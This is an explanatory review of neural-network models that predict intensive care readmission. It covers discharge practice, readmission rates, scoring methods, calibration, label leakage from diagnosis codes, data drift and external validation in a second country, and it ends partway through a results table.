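# Neural-network predictors of intensive care readmission: validation, drift and clinician oversight before and after deployment

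## The discharge decision and what a readmission score tells a doctor

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. It has ventilators, drugs to support blood pressure, and enough nurses to watch each patient closely. Most patients who survive their ICU stay move to an ordinary ward, but some get worse and have to come back. An ICU readmission is a return to the ICU during the same hospital stay, counted within a stated window such as 48 hours or 7 days after the transfer. A readmission score is a formula or computer model that uses a patient's records at the end of the ICU stay to estimate the chance of readmission, or of death, within that window. Doctors could add up the earliest scores by hand. The newer ones include neural networks, which use measurements from the whole stay. Researchers propose using them to help with the discharge decision,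 which doctors have mostly made by judgement.

### How patients leave intensive care

Patients get much less nursing attention once they leave intensive care. *The current state of intensive care unit discharge practices* (Hiller, Burisch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 219 ICU doctors, nurses and bed managers in 40 countries, with nearly half of the respondents in Germany. The most common daytime staffing in the ICU was two patients to a nurse. On general wards it was six to ten by day and ten to twenty at night. The ICU doctor on duty mostly made the final decision to discharge, usually after a round with nurses and physiotherapists, and only a third of respondents consulted other departments. More than half said their unit had no specific discharge criteria. Many respondents skipped questions (only 85 answered the one about criteria), so these proportions are rough, but they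 are consistent with a decision based largely on one doctor's assessment.

The timing of discharge also depends on when a ward bed becomes free. Vollam, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care*, mapped the discharge process at three British hospitals. The ICU team decides, normally on the morning round, that the patient no longer needs organ support or drugs that only the ICU gives. Staff then write the handover, remove lines and monitoring, and convert the charts to a format the ward can use. At a hospital-wide meeting, staff compare the ICU's needs with the free beds, and a bed manager allots one. The ICU then waits for the patient in that bed to go home. A delay at any step pushes the transfer into the evening.

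### Too early and too late

Vollam and colleagues also reviewed 40 cases in detail, 20 of them deaths after ICU discharge that reviewers had judged probably avoidable and 20 of them patients who survived. They called a discharge premature if the patient left with clinical problems that did not respond to ward treatment within 48 hours, and they judged that premature discharge had contributed to four of the avoidable deaths. In the case they present as typical, staff moved a patient overnight with low blood pressure and did not mention it in the handover notes. The patient's early warning score, a sum of points for abnormal vital signs, stayed high from arrival through the night, but nobody asked for more help after a first call. The patient went back to intensive care the next afternoon and died within a day. Of the 28 patients in the sample who left between 16:00 and 08:00, 12 reached the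 ward with a score above the trigger for calling help, and ward staff followed the protocol for two of them. The cases illustrate how harm happens, but the counts can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because half the cases were chosen for an avoidable death.

Patients transferred out of intensive care at night generally do worse, though leaving before they are ready may explain more of this than the hour does. *Association Between Nighttime Discharge from the Intensive Care Unit and Hospital Mortality* describes a British study by Goldfrad and Rowan in which night discharge was associated with higher mortality, but not after the analysis adjusted for premature discharge.

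Keeping patients too long is more common. Bagshaw, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Costs of Avoidable Delays in Intensive Care Unit Discharge*, followed 28,904 patients in all 17 adult ICUs in the Canadian province of Alberta. They allowed four hours for a transfer and counted the rest of the wait as avoidable. Seven in ten patients had some avoidable time, which took up 12.8% of all ICU bed-days. Tiruvoipati, Botha and colleagues (2017), in *Intensive care discharge delay is associated with increased hospital length of stay*, found that half of the patients in five Australian units waited more than six hours, three quarters of them because no ward bed was available. Delirium was more frequent among patients who waited over 24 hours (11% against 6%). Delay also makes after-hours transfers more common, as 34% of the delayed patients left after hours, against 10% of the others.

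It is much less clear whether waiting harms the patient who waits. Forster, Bihari and colleagues (2020), in *The Association between Discharge Delay from Intensive Care and Patient Outcomes*, analysed about a million patients from 190 ICUs in Australia and New Zealand. Adjusted hospital mortality fell as the delay grew and was lowest at 48 to 72 hours, when the odds of death were 13% lower than with prompt discharge. Readmissions also fell. The Alberta data are consistent with these findings. Selection may explain some of this, since patients who worsen while waiting tend to stay, and those who leave after two days have already shown that they are stable. But the result makes it hard to argue that an extra day in the ICU is bad for a frail patient's survival. The clearer risk is to another patient waiting for the same bed in an emergency department or recovery room. *Delayed Admission to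 the Intensive Care Unit and Mortality of Critically Ill Adults* explains that treatment at this stage is time-sensitive and that those places lack the ICU's staffing and equipment.

A readmission score could in principle help doctors avoid both discharging a patient who looks well but is not and keeping one who could have left the day before.

### How common readmission is

*The epidemiology of ICU readmissions across ten health systems* (Amagai, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent American figures. It covers 185,241 adult ICU admissions, combining 2020 and 2021 records from 19 US hospitals with MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients from one Boston hospital. Patients returned to the ICU during the same hospital stay after 8.6% of ICU discharges. The rate of unplanned returns was 1.9% within one day of discharge, 3.4% within two days and 4.5% within three. Of the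 patients who returned, 20.6% died in hospital, compared with 2.1% of those who did not. *Readmissions to a Surgical Intensive Care Unit* reports a wider gap in a single unit, 27.1% compared with 1.48%. Neither comparison shows that the return caused the deaths or that a later discharge would have prevented them, because patients who return are sicker to begin with.

Readmission rates vary a good deal from place to place. In *Predictors of and hospital-level variation in intensive care unit readmissions in Japan*, Ohbe, Sasabuchi and colleagues (2025) studied 552,545 patients in 401 hospitals and found that 4.0% returned to intensive care at some point but only 0.9% within two calendar days. A third of the returns came two weeks or more after discharge, when the original decision probably had little to do with them, which is one reason to count only readmissions within a short window.

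Counting only readmissions also leaves out patients who die on the ward without returning to the ICU. In *ICU Readmission and In-Hospital Mortality Rates for Patients Discharged from the ICU*, a study of a single unit, 126 of 1,190 patients were readmitted and 192 died on the ward. Training a model only on readmission would label those 192 patients as successful discharges. Many researchers therefore use a composite outcome that counts either readmission or death within the window as an event. This composite is harder to interpret because some of these deaths are expected. Ohbe and colleagues found 20,530 patients who died in hospital without returning to the ICU, almost as many as returned, and nearly half of them were still on life-sustaining treatment on the day they left the ICU.

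### Scores before neural networks

*The stability and workload index for transfer score* (Gajic, Malinchoc and colleagues, 2008) introduced SWIFT, which was derived from 1,131 medical ICU patients, of whom 100 had an unplanned readmission and five died unexpectedly after discharge. SWIFT assigns points for five inputs: where the patient was before the ICU, length of ICU stay, level of consciousness on the Glasgow Coma Scale, oxygen in the arterial blood relative to oxygen in the air breathed, and carbon dioxide in the blood. A patient who came from a ward (8 points), stayed four days (1), is fully awake (0), and has moderately reduced oxygen (5) and normal carbon dioxide (0) scores 14, just under the original cut-off of 15. Raised carbon dioxide would add 5 points and put the patient above the cut-off.

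Gajic and colleagues measured how well SWIFT ranked patients using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. SWIFT reached 0.75, against 0.62 for APACHE III, a general score of illness severity. Doctors later tried SWIFT on ward rounds.

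In *Readmissions and Death after ICU Discharge*, Badawi and Breslow (2012), both at Philips Healthcare, had records of 704,963 patients from 402 ICUs in 219 US hospitals. They built separate regression models for readmission within 48 hours (23 inputs) and death within 48 hours (26 inputs). The death model had an AUROC of 0.92, but the readmission model reached only 0.71. Readmission was no easier to predict than it had been with SWIFT, despite hundreds of times more patients and nearly five times as many inputs. Badawi and Breslow suspect that much of what leads to readmission is not visible in the chart at discharge, such as the quality of care on the ward and local habits in deciding who gets an ICU bed. An odd pattern in their data supports this explanation. Above a very high white cell count, the risk of death kept rising while the risk of readmission fell.

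### What a neural network does differently

Both of these older tools come from logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results into a total z, and turns the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Anyone can look up the model's weights, but an analyst has to specify in advance every point where the relationship between a variable and the outcome changes. In Badawi and Breslow's data, the odds of death fell by 6% with each extra heartbeat per minute up to 60 and rose by 5% with each beat above 60. The model could use this pattern only because the analysts had allowed the slope to change at 60.

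Boosted decision trees find such bends automatically. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no splits (is the heart rate above 110? is the patient over 70?) that ends in a number. The method fits one small tree, fits a second to the remaining errors, and so on, then adds up the results of hundreds of trees. The trees can also capture combinations that nobody specified, such as a fast heart rate counting for more in an old patient than in a young one. But the input is normally one row of figures per patient, so somebody must first decide whether to summarize five days of blood pressure by the last value, the lowest or the average. The best-documented readmission product at the bedside uses boosted trees.

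A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, bending the result a little at each layer, and a training procedure adjusts all the weights together until the predictions fit past cases. The recurrent kind suits hourly or daily measurements. It goes through the stay one time step at a time and carries along a list of numbers, h, that serves as a running summary:

hₜ = f(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b)

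Here xₜ holds the current hour's measurements, hₜ₋₁ is the summary of the earlier hours, W, U and b are weights fixed in training, and f is a nonlinear function. A final step much like logistic regression turns the last summary into a risk. Suppose two patients both leave with an oxygen saturation of 94%, one up from 88% the day before and the other down from 98%. A regression on the last value gives them the same risk, but a recurrent network can distinguish them even if nobody has calculated a slope.

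Some evidence suggests that this helps. *Predictive Modeling for Readmission to Intensive Care* (2023), a systematic review of 33 articles, found that models performed worst when a general severity score or SWIFT was the only predictor, and better when they followed routine measurements over time in a narrowly defined group of patients. *Deep learning models for ICU readmission prediction*, a 2025 review of neural networks for this task, reports a median AUROC gain of 11% over traditional models. However, a network may have many thousands of weights that a doctor cannot interpret individually, and it will learn any regularity in the records, including quirks of one hospital's record-keeping.

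### From a ranking to a flag

Suppose that 1,000 patients leave an ICU and 70 of them return or die within the window. The model flags patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold set by the hospital. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who are flagged, so at 50% sensitivity the model flags 35 of the 70. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who are not flagged, so at 85% specificity the model flags about 140 of the other 930. Staff therefore receive about 175 flags, of which 35, or one in five, are correct. This proportion is the positive predictive value. The other 35 patients who return or die are not flagged. The absence of a flag is weak reassurance because the risk among unflagged patients is still about 4%, compared with 7% among all patients.

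The harm from 140 false flags depends on how the hospital responds to a flag. The false flags may be acceptable if each flag leads to a visit from a follow-up nurse. But if each flag keeps a patient in the ICU for another night, the hospital uses 175 extra bed-nights for every 1,000 discharges, most of them for patients who would have been fine without the extra night.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. With p for the proportion of patients who have it,

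positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 25 patients in 1,000 have the outcome, about the 48-hour readmission rate in the 2012 data, one flag in 13 is right. At Japan's rate of 0.9%, it would be one in 34. A vendor's figure from a hospital with many readmissions will therefore overstate how often the product's flags are right in a hospital with few.

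Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other, as the readmission model of Badawi and Breslow shows on the patients they held back for testing:

| Flag if predicted risk is above | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.4% | 19.3% | 3.0% |
| 2.5% | 65.8% | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 29.6% | 90.3% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 99.0% | 12.9% |

No row separates the two groups well, because their predicted risks overlap too much. At discharge, the median was 3.3% for patients who came back and 2.0% for those who did not. The best row depends on how harmful it is to miss a patient compared with raising a false flag, and a measure called net benefit expresses that trade-off as a single number.

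AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are correct. Doubling every predicted risk leaves it unchanged, although a doctor who reads 20% may well act differently from one who reads 10%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten of the patients given a 10% risk has the outcome. A model can be accurate on average and still underestimate the risk for some groups. Badawi and Breslow's readmission model was nearly exact overall, with 5,955 readmissions predicted and 5,949 observed, but medical ICUs had 12% more than predicted. Their death model did worse in neurological units, with 82 deaths predicted and 108 observed.

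All those figures come from a random split, so the models were built and tested on patients from the same hospitals. External validation is a harder test that uses patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. When SWIFT was externally validated in a European medical-surgical unit, its AUROC was 0.70, not far below the original 0.75, but its calibration was weaker. According to *Deep learning models for ICU readmission prediction*, few neural networks have been externally validated, and those that were performed less well in that test.

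### Why a good score can go bad

Passing a test at a new hospital shows only that a model worked there during the test period. Data drift is change over time in the patients, the records, or the relationship between them and the outcome, and each kind needs a different remedy.

A hospital's mix of patients changes when it opens a transplant programme or a pandemic fills its beds. The model must then make predictions for more patients of kinds that were rare in its training data, and those predictions may be poor even if nothing else has changed.

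A change in what a hospital records can raise predicted risks even when patients are no sicker. One input to the 2012 readmission model is whether the laboratory measured the patient's lactate in the last 24 hours. About 94% of patients had no such measurement, and those who did had 26% higher odds of readmission, presumably because doctors order the test when they are worried. If the laboratory began to report lactate with every routine blood sample, nearly every patient would count as tested, and predicted risks would rise.

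The link to the outcome changes when patients with the same chart data come to have a different risk. Opening a step-down unit, which provides more nursing than a ward and less than an ICU, could cause this. In Badawi and Breslow's data, patients who went to one had 36% lower odds of readmission than patients with the same predicted risk who went to a general ward. Amagai and colleagues, comparing whole hospitals, found similar rates with and without such units, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The link may also change simply with time. In Japan, Ohbe and colleagues found 18% higher odds of early readmission in 2020–2022 than in 2018–2019, after adjusting for the patients' condition and the type of hospital. Automated monitoring of the inputs can detect the first two sorts of change within days, but a hospital can detect a change in the link only after it has collected outcomes and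 compared them with the predictions.

### What a hospital has to find out

Published results are a poor guide to whether a score will work in a doctor's own hospital. *Deep learning models for ICU readmission prediction* rates the quality of the evidence on neural networks as poor, and most of the models come from single American centres. Hospitals also differ in ways that patient charts don't record. Ohbe and colleagues estimated that the odds of readmission typically differ about twofold between similar patients in two randomly chosen Japanese hospitals, and neither the patients' condition nor the size and type of the hospital explained the difference.

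Every readmission model was developed without some groups of patients. Gajic and colleagues studied only patients who needed more than 24 hours of intensive care, and Badawi and Breslow excluded anyone with a do-not-resuscitate order. A hospital that runs such a model on all its discharges will also get scores for the excluded groups, with no evidence that those scores are accurate.

A readmission score may stop working after launch. Somebody has to keep collecting outcomes to notice when that happens, and needs the authority to switch the score off.

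Showing doctors a readmission score may not improve their discharge decisions. A predicted risk of 15% describes what happened to similar patients under the care they received. It doesn't estimate how another day in the ICU would affect this patient, and the doctor may already have been worried. Gajic and colleagues ended their 2008 abstract by saying that nobody knew whether discharge decisions based on SWIFT would reduce readmissions or improve outcomes. A higher AUROC can't answer that question, which requires comparing patients whose doctors had the score with patients whose doctors did not.

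## Recurrent networks trained on one Boston hospital's records

Most research on neural networks for ICU readmission uses American records, and much of it uses records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital's database, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), is open to any researcher who obtains credentials and signs a data use agreement. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and holds 61,532 ICU stays by 46,476 patients, with bedside measurements, prescriptions and diagnosis codes. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, starts in 2008, so the two overlap. The curators shifted all the dates to protect patients, so a researcher can see that a patient came back after three days but can't tell in which year. This makes it hard to check whether a model trained on the early years of MIMIC-III still works on the later ones.

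The two best-known early studies used MIMIC-III. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis and prediction of unplanned intensive care unit readmission*, trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with an extra store for older information. Barbieri, Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Architectures for Predicting Readmission to the ICU*, compared 13 network designs on 45,298 stays. The designs are dated, but later work has kept many of these teams' choices about data and outcomes.

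### From the record to a risk

Lin and colleagues split the last 48 hours of each ICU stay into hourly steps. At each step the network receives 390 numbers. Of these, 59 encode 17 items from the bedside chart, such as heart rate, glucose and level of consciousness, and 14 encode age, gender, race and type of insurance. Another 300 encode the patient's diagnoses. Nurses don't record every chart item every hour, so the program fills gaps with the last recorded value. The remaining 17 numbers show whether each item was actually measured that hour.

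Barbieri and colleagues gave their networks individual events instead of hourly data. The networks represent each diagnosis, procedure, drug or vital sign as an embedding, a short list of numbers adjusted during training to improve the prediction. Some of their designs add the time since the event to this list, and others reduce the event's influence as time passes.

Ten of the 13 designs then use a gated recurrent unit. The simple recurrent network rewrites its whole running summary at every step, so it easily loses something that happened 40 hours ago. A gated unit computes how much of the summary to replace:

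zₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

rₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

cₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b₃)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ cₜ

As before, xₜ is the new input, hₜ₋₁ is the summary so far, and the W, U and b terms are weights. The function σ, which turns a total into a probability in logistic regression, keeps zₜ and rₜ between 0 and 1. The function tanh keeps values between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The reset gate, rₜ, sets how much of the old summary goes into the candidate, cₜ, which is a proposed new summary. The update gate, zₜ, sets how far the summary moves from its old value towards the candidate. Suppose one entry of the summary is 0.2 and the candidate is 0.8. With an update gate of 0.05, as might happen in an uneventful hour, the entry moves to 0.23. With a gate of 0.9, as might happen after a sudden fall in oxygen saturation, it moves to 0.74.

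An LSTM works on the same principle but keeps a second list beside the summary, with separate gates for keeping old content, adding new content and passing content on. The summary in Lin and colleagues' network has only 16 entries. Both teams also ran a second pass backwards through the data, which is legitimate because all of those hours have passed by discharge.

In the basic LSTM, a last step like logistic regression turns the final summary into a predicted risk, p. Training compares p with what happened, y, which is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not, using the loss

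loss = −[y·ln(p) + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)].

If a patient was readmitted, the loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 90% and 2.30 for a prediction of 10%. The training program changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss.

Stays without a readmission outnumbered the others by about seven to one, so Barbieri and colleagues changed this loss to give errors on readmitted patients proportionally more weight. This raises the predictions, and a patient whose true risk is 12% will tend to get about 50%. The change need not worsen the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, but a doctor can't read the output as a risk until somebody has recalibrated the model. Neither paper reports calibration.

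### A small margin over logistic regression

Lin and colleagues got their best result by adding a convolutional layer to the LSTM to detect short patterns across neighbouring hours. This model reached an AUROC of 0.791, against 0.777 for their best logistic regression, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The regression was a strong baseline because it used the same diagnoses and demographic data, plus summaries of how each measurement rose, fell and varied over the 48 hours.

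At a threshold of 0.5, the network's sensitivity was 74% and the regression's 68%. When the team set both models to a specificity of about 85%, the gap shrank to 2.3 percentage points (54.8% against 52.5%). At that specificity, the network found about five more patients per 1,000 discharges in their data.

The team attributes the gain to the network's ability to detect instability. One patient's heart rate swung widely around a normal value, so a straight line through the readings was almost flat and the regression missed the danger. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. Of 12 measurements, only glucose and oxygen saturation fluctuated significantly more in patients whom only the network identified than in patients whom only the regression identified.

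Barbieri and colleagues found a much larger margin, with an AUROC of 0.748 for their best network and 0.659 for their logistic regression. However, the regression used only background variables and the latest vital signs, while the networks also used diagnoses, procedures and drugs. The gap therefore reflects both the type of model and the extra data, and Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that the data account for most of it. The choice of network mattered less. All ten recurrent designs scored between 0.727 and 0.748, and the three without a recurrent part scored between 0.689 and 0.717. At the cut-off the team chose, fewer than one in four of the best network's flags would be correct.

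The wider literature is consistent with a small gain. *A comprehensive review of ICU readmission prediction models* (Gharib, Émériaud and Cheriet, 2025) covers 66 papers on return to intensive care during the same hospital stay. Most of the logistic regressions it describes have AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.76, and it concludes that machine learning has improved on this only moderately.

### What counts as the outcome

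The 2019 network (0.791) and the 2020 network (0.748) predict different outcomes, so the higher score does not mean the 2019 network is better. Badawi and Breslow's regression models show how much results can differ when only the outcome changes.

| Model | Outcome | Window | Share with the outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, network | Return to ICU or death | 30 days | 23.3% | 0.791 |
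| Barbieri and colleagues, network | Return to ICU | 30 days | 12.1% | 0.748 |
| Badawi and Breslow, regression | Return to ICU | 48 hours | 2.5% | 0.71 |
| Badawi and Breslow, regression | Death | 48 hours | 0.9% | 0.92 |

Lin and colleagues counted 11,290 stays as positive. In 3,555 of them, the patient went to a ward and came back to intensive care, which is what doctors usually mean by an ICU readmission. In 3,205, the patient left hospital before returning. In the other 4,530 (40%), the patient died on the ward or after going home.

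Including deaths tends to raise the AUROC because death is easier to predict than readmission. For any single score, the AUROC for a composite outcome is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, provided each part is compared with the same event-free patients. Suppose a score ranks deaths with an AUROC of 0.92 and readmissions with 0.71, the figures from the 2012 models, and 40% of the events are deaths. The composite AUROC is then 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.79, almost exactly the LSTM's result. The calculation shows that a composite AUROC of 0.79 is compatible with ordinary prediction of readmission, but it proves nothing about the LSTM, because the 2012 figures come from two separate models and a shorter window.

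Barbieri and colleagues avoided this by removing 3,318 stays after which the patient died within 30 days without returning to intensive care. But nobody knows on the day of discharge which patients will die, so in practice the model would also score patients like those excluded from its training data.

Patients with treatment limits complicate both approaches. Some leave intensive care for comfort care on a ward, where staff expect them to die. With a composite outcome, predicting these deaths counts as a success for the model, but the deaths are easy to predict and predicting them doesn't help a doctor decide whether to delay a discharge. If researchers include these patients in a model of readmission alone, they count as patients who did well. Badawi and Breslow excluded them. Neither of the MIMIC-III studies lists treatment limits among its exclusions, and "encounter for palliative care"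 is one of the diagnoses most strongly associated with readmission in Barbieri and colleagues' model.

The length of the window also matters. A 30-day window takes in many later illnesses, so a model's score probably depends more on information about chronic disease than on the last day's measurements. Lin and colleagues' tests offer weak evidence for this. With diagnoses included, an LSTM scored 0.777 using the first 48 hours of the stay and 0.784 using the last 48 hours, but many ICU stays last two days or less, and for those patients the two periods are largely the same. Neither team trained the same network on several outcome definitions, so it is unknown how much either result depends on the definition.

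### Diagnosis codes written after the event

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that did not yet exist at the time of prediction. In these studies, the likely source is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a 2025 tutorial, coders typically enter these codes after the patient has gone home, with no record of when a doctor made each diagnosis.

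A patient might leave intensive care on Monday, have a cardiac arrest on the ward on Wednesday, return to the ICU and go home two weeks later. The coder lists the cardiac arrest, and MIMIC attaches that code to the whole hospital admission. If a researcher uses the admission's codes to predict on Monday whether the patient will come back, the model's inputs include the cardiac arrest that led to the patient's return.

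Both early studies used such codes. Barbieri and colleagues state that they made the simplifying assumption that diagnosis and procedure codes are available at ICU discharge. The procedures their model ranks as riskiest include cardiopulmonary resuscitation and the reopening of a recent chest incision. Either could have happened before the patient left intensive care or could be the reason the patient returned, and the codes don't show which. Lin and colleagues summed the embeddings of all of a patient's recorded diseases. They present these as information about chronic illness but describe no step that removes diagnoses made after the transfer.

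The effect on the results could be large. When Lin and colleagues removed the codes from their LSTM's inputs, its AUROC fell from 0.784 to 0.704. Plain logistic regression with the codes scored 0.770, so the loss of 0.08 is nearly six times the LSTM's original margin over logistic regression and puts it well below the simpler model. Not all of the loss is leakage, because doctors know about a patient's diabetes or heart failure on the day of discharge. An LSTM limited to what doctors know that day would probably score between 0.704 and 0.784.

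Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained simple models on MIMIC-IV to predict death during an admission from that admission's diagnosis codes alone. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, with "brain death" and "cardiac arrest" among its strongest predictors. They then reviewed 92 widely cited MIMIC studies that predicted events within an admission and found that 37 had used its diagnosis codes, despite warnings against this in the documentation of both databases. Their experiment covered only death, so it does not show how much these codes inflate measured performance for readmission.

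A hospital could not run either network as tested, because the diagnosis codes don't exist on the morning of the discharge decision. In Lin and colleagues' design, those codes supply 300 of the 390 numbers at every step. Replacing them with zeros would describe a patient with no diseases, unlike nearly every patient in the training data. Developers could instead use codes from earlier admissions, or a list of current problems that doctors keep up to date, with a time for each entry. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only data that the hospital's system had already stored by the time of the prediction. MIMIC has no problem lists and no times for its codes, so a team that wanted to use problem lists would need other data. With either substitute, the team would have to train and test the model again.

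### What pooling the studies can and cannot tell a hospital

*Deep learning models for ICU readmission prediction*, the systematic review from October 2025, shows that these weaknesses are common. It covers 49 models from 24 studies published up to March 2025. Besides the lack of external validation, the reviewers found a substantial risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or analysis that could make a model look better than it is. Only two studies used data from outside the United States, and only three shared their code, even though many used public databases.

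The reviewers combined the AUROCs of the eleven studies that reported enough data. The average was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.84). Heterogeneity, the share of the variation between studies that chance cannot explain, was 99.9%. The studies differed in their patients, outcomes, windows and network designs, so the average does not describe any particular model or hospital.

The confidence interval measures uncertainty about the average alone, not the range of results a hospital should expect. A rough calculation from its width puts the standard deviation between studies at about 0.1, so the next study could plausibly report anything from below 0.6, little better than guessing, to above 0.95. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis, gives such a range for sepsis models. The average AUROC across its 34 reports was 0.913, and the 95% prediction interval,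 the range expected in a new setting, was 0.660 to 0.983.

Even this may be too optimistic, because studies that reuse the same patients are not independent. Partly for this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, did not pool its results. It cites repeated use of MIMIC and of eICU, a database from many American hospitals. Eleven readmission studies that draw on a few databases contain less information than studies from eleven hospitals would.

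In the readmission review, models restricted to patients with a particular disease had an average AUROC of 0.92, with heterogeneity of only 17.1%. A narrower group may allow a model to use more specific signs. But patients with the same disease also tend to resemble each other, which normally makes them harder to rank, so the jump from 0.78 to 0.92 calls for some suspicion. Networks overfit small groups more easily, and low heterogeneity is less reassuring if the studies share a data source. Performance can also drop on data from elsewhere. In the sepsis review, the AUROC of models predicting death in patients with sepsis-related liver injury ranged from 0.880 in MIMIC-III to 0.697 in eICU. A hospital that wants a score for every discharge also can't use a model built for one diagnosis.

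### A causal model in 2026

Another weakness is that a model can predict well from signs that nobody can act on. Remoundou, Koumantakis and Roussaki, who co-wrote the readmission review, later tried to address this in *Mitigating Clinical Confounding in AI Models* (2026). They used 53,639 patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 11.5% returned to intensive care within 30 days. They trained an LSTM and a boosted-tree model in the usual way, then estimated how a longer ICU stay would change each patient's risk and gave both models that estimate as an extra input. The LSTM's AUROC barely changed, from 0.734 to 0.736. The boosted trees improved from 0.652 to 0.691, though this may simply be because the extra input came from a second model trained on the same outcome.

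The predicted risks were inaccurate. They differed from the observed rates by an average of about 31 percentage points in three of the four models, and by 38 in the boosted trees with the causal input. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome (lower is better), ranged from 0.194 to 0.245. Giving every patient the same 11.5% risk would have scored 0.102. The paper is also inconsistent about the share of readmissions that the causal boosted trees found, which is 47% in the results table but about 30% when calculated from a figure in the text.

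Remoundou and colleagues repeated several choices from the earlier studies. They left out patients who died, and they chose 30 days partly because a shorter window would have left too few readmissions to train on. The inputs include the numbers of diagnoses and medicines. Patients had 42 medicines on average, which suggests that the count covers the whole hospital stay, and patients who return to intensive care will receive more medicines. The LSTM also received only the last laboratory values, so its lead over the boosted trees is weak evidence that following a patient over time improves prediction.

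Their main clinical claim is that a longer stay lowers the risk of readmission by 3.8%. In the raw data, by contrast, readmitted patients had stayed longer the first time, presumably because they were sicker. The adjusted result agrees in direction with the large Australian and New Zealand study of delayed discharge. But it comes from a causal forest, a method that is valid only if the data include everything that affects both length of stay and readmission, and the team's own causal graph indicates hidden factors behind that relationship. They describe the estimate as a hypothesis and advise against treating it as a rule for discharge.

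## Models tested in a second country

Teams tested the early Boston networks on patients from the hospital that had supplied the training data. Three later studies used data from a second country. *AI-Driven Predictions of Readmission and Mortality for Improved Discharge Decisions* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network trained on Boston patients and tested in Chuncheon, South Korea. *Multicenter validation of a machine learning model* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained in Seoul and tested on two American databases. The German study *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) compares a recurrent network with a model that doctors could inspect piece by piece, then repeats part of the work on Boston data.

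### From Boston to Chuncheon

Heo and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,261 ICU stays in Boston from MIMIC-IV and validated it externally on 4,852 stays at Kangwon National University Hospital in South Korea. The outcome was an unplanned return to intensive care, or death, within seven days of the move to a ward. This occurred after 6.8% of the Boston stays and 7.1% of the Korean stays. The 26 inputs cover age, sex, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments such as dialysis. They exclude diagnosis codes, which can cause leakage. The team averaged each measurement over the day, which removes the hour-to-hour changes that Lin and colleagues thought gave their network its advantage.

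Carrying the last value forward, as Lin and colleagues did to fill gaps in the record, makes a white cell count from five days ago count as much as one from this morning. The team's main network, GRU-D++, builds on GRU-D, a gated recurrent unit in which old measurements lose influence ("D" is for decay). When a measurement is missing, GRU-D fills in

x̂ = γ·x_last + (1 − γ)·x_mean, where γ = exp(−max(0, w·δ + b)).

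Here x_last is the patient's last measured value, x_mean is the average in the training data, and δ is the time since the last measurement. The network learns w and b for each input during training. Suppose a patient's last white cell count was 16, the average is 10, w is 0.22 per day and b is zero. After one day γ is 0.80 and the network fills in 14.8. After five days γ is 0.33 and it fills in 12.0. GRU-D also shrinks its running summary as the gaps lengthen, and it receives a marker showing whether staff measured each input. GRU-D assumes that every input has a value at the first step. GRU-D++ does not, so it can fill in an input that nobody has measured yet.

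AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. It is roughly the average share of flags that are correct across all levels of sensitivity. Random scores would give an AUPR of about 0.07 here.

| Model | Boston AUROC | Boston AUPR | Chuncheon AUROC | Chuncheon AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.769 | 0.317 | 0.759 | 0.260 |
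| Decision tree | 0.715 | 0.226 | 0.665 | 0.160 |
| Random forest (many trees, averaged) | 0.779 | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.237 |
| Boosted trees | 0.777 | 0.331 | 0.736 | 0.230 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.784 | 0.346 | 0.746 | 0.247 |
| GRU | 0.787 | 0.352 | 0.745 | 0.242 |
| LSTM | 0.787 | 0.355 | 0.747 | 0.240 |
| GRU-D | 0.799 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.249 |
| GRU-D++ | 0.802 | 0.383 | 0.756 | 0.237 |
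| GRU-D++, fine-tuned on 10% of Korean stays | – | – | 0.752 | 0.243 |
| on 20% | – | – | 0.755 | 0.250 |
| on 30% | – | – | 0.759 | 0.249 |
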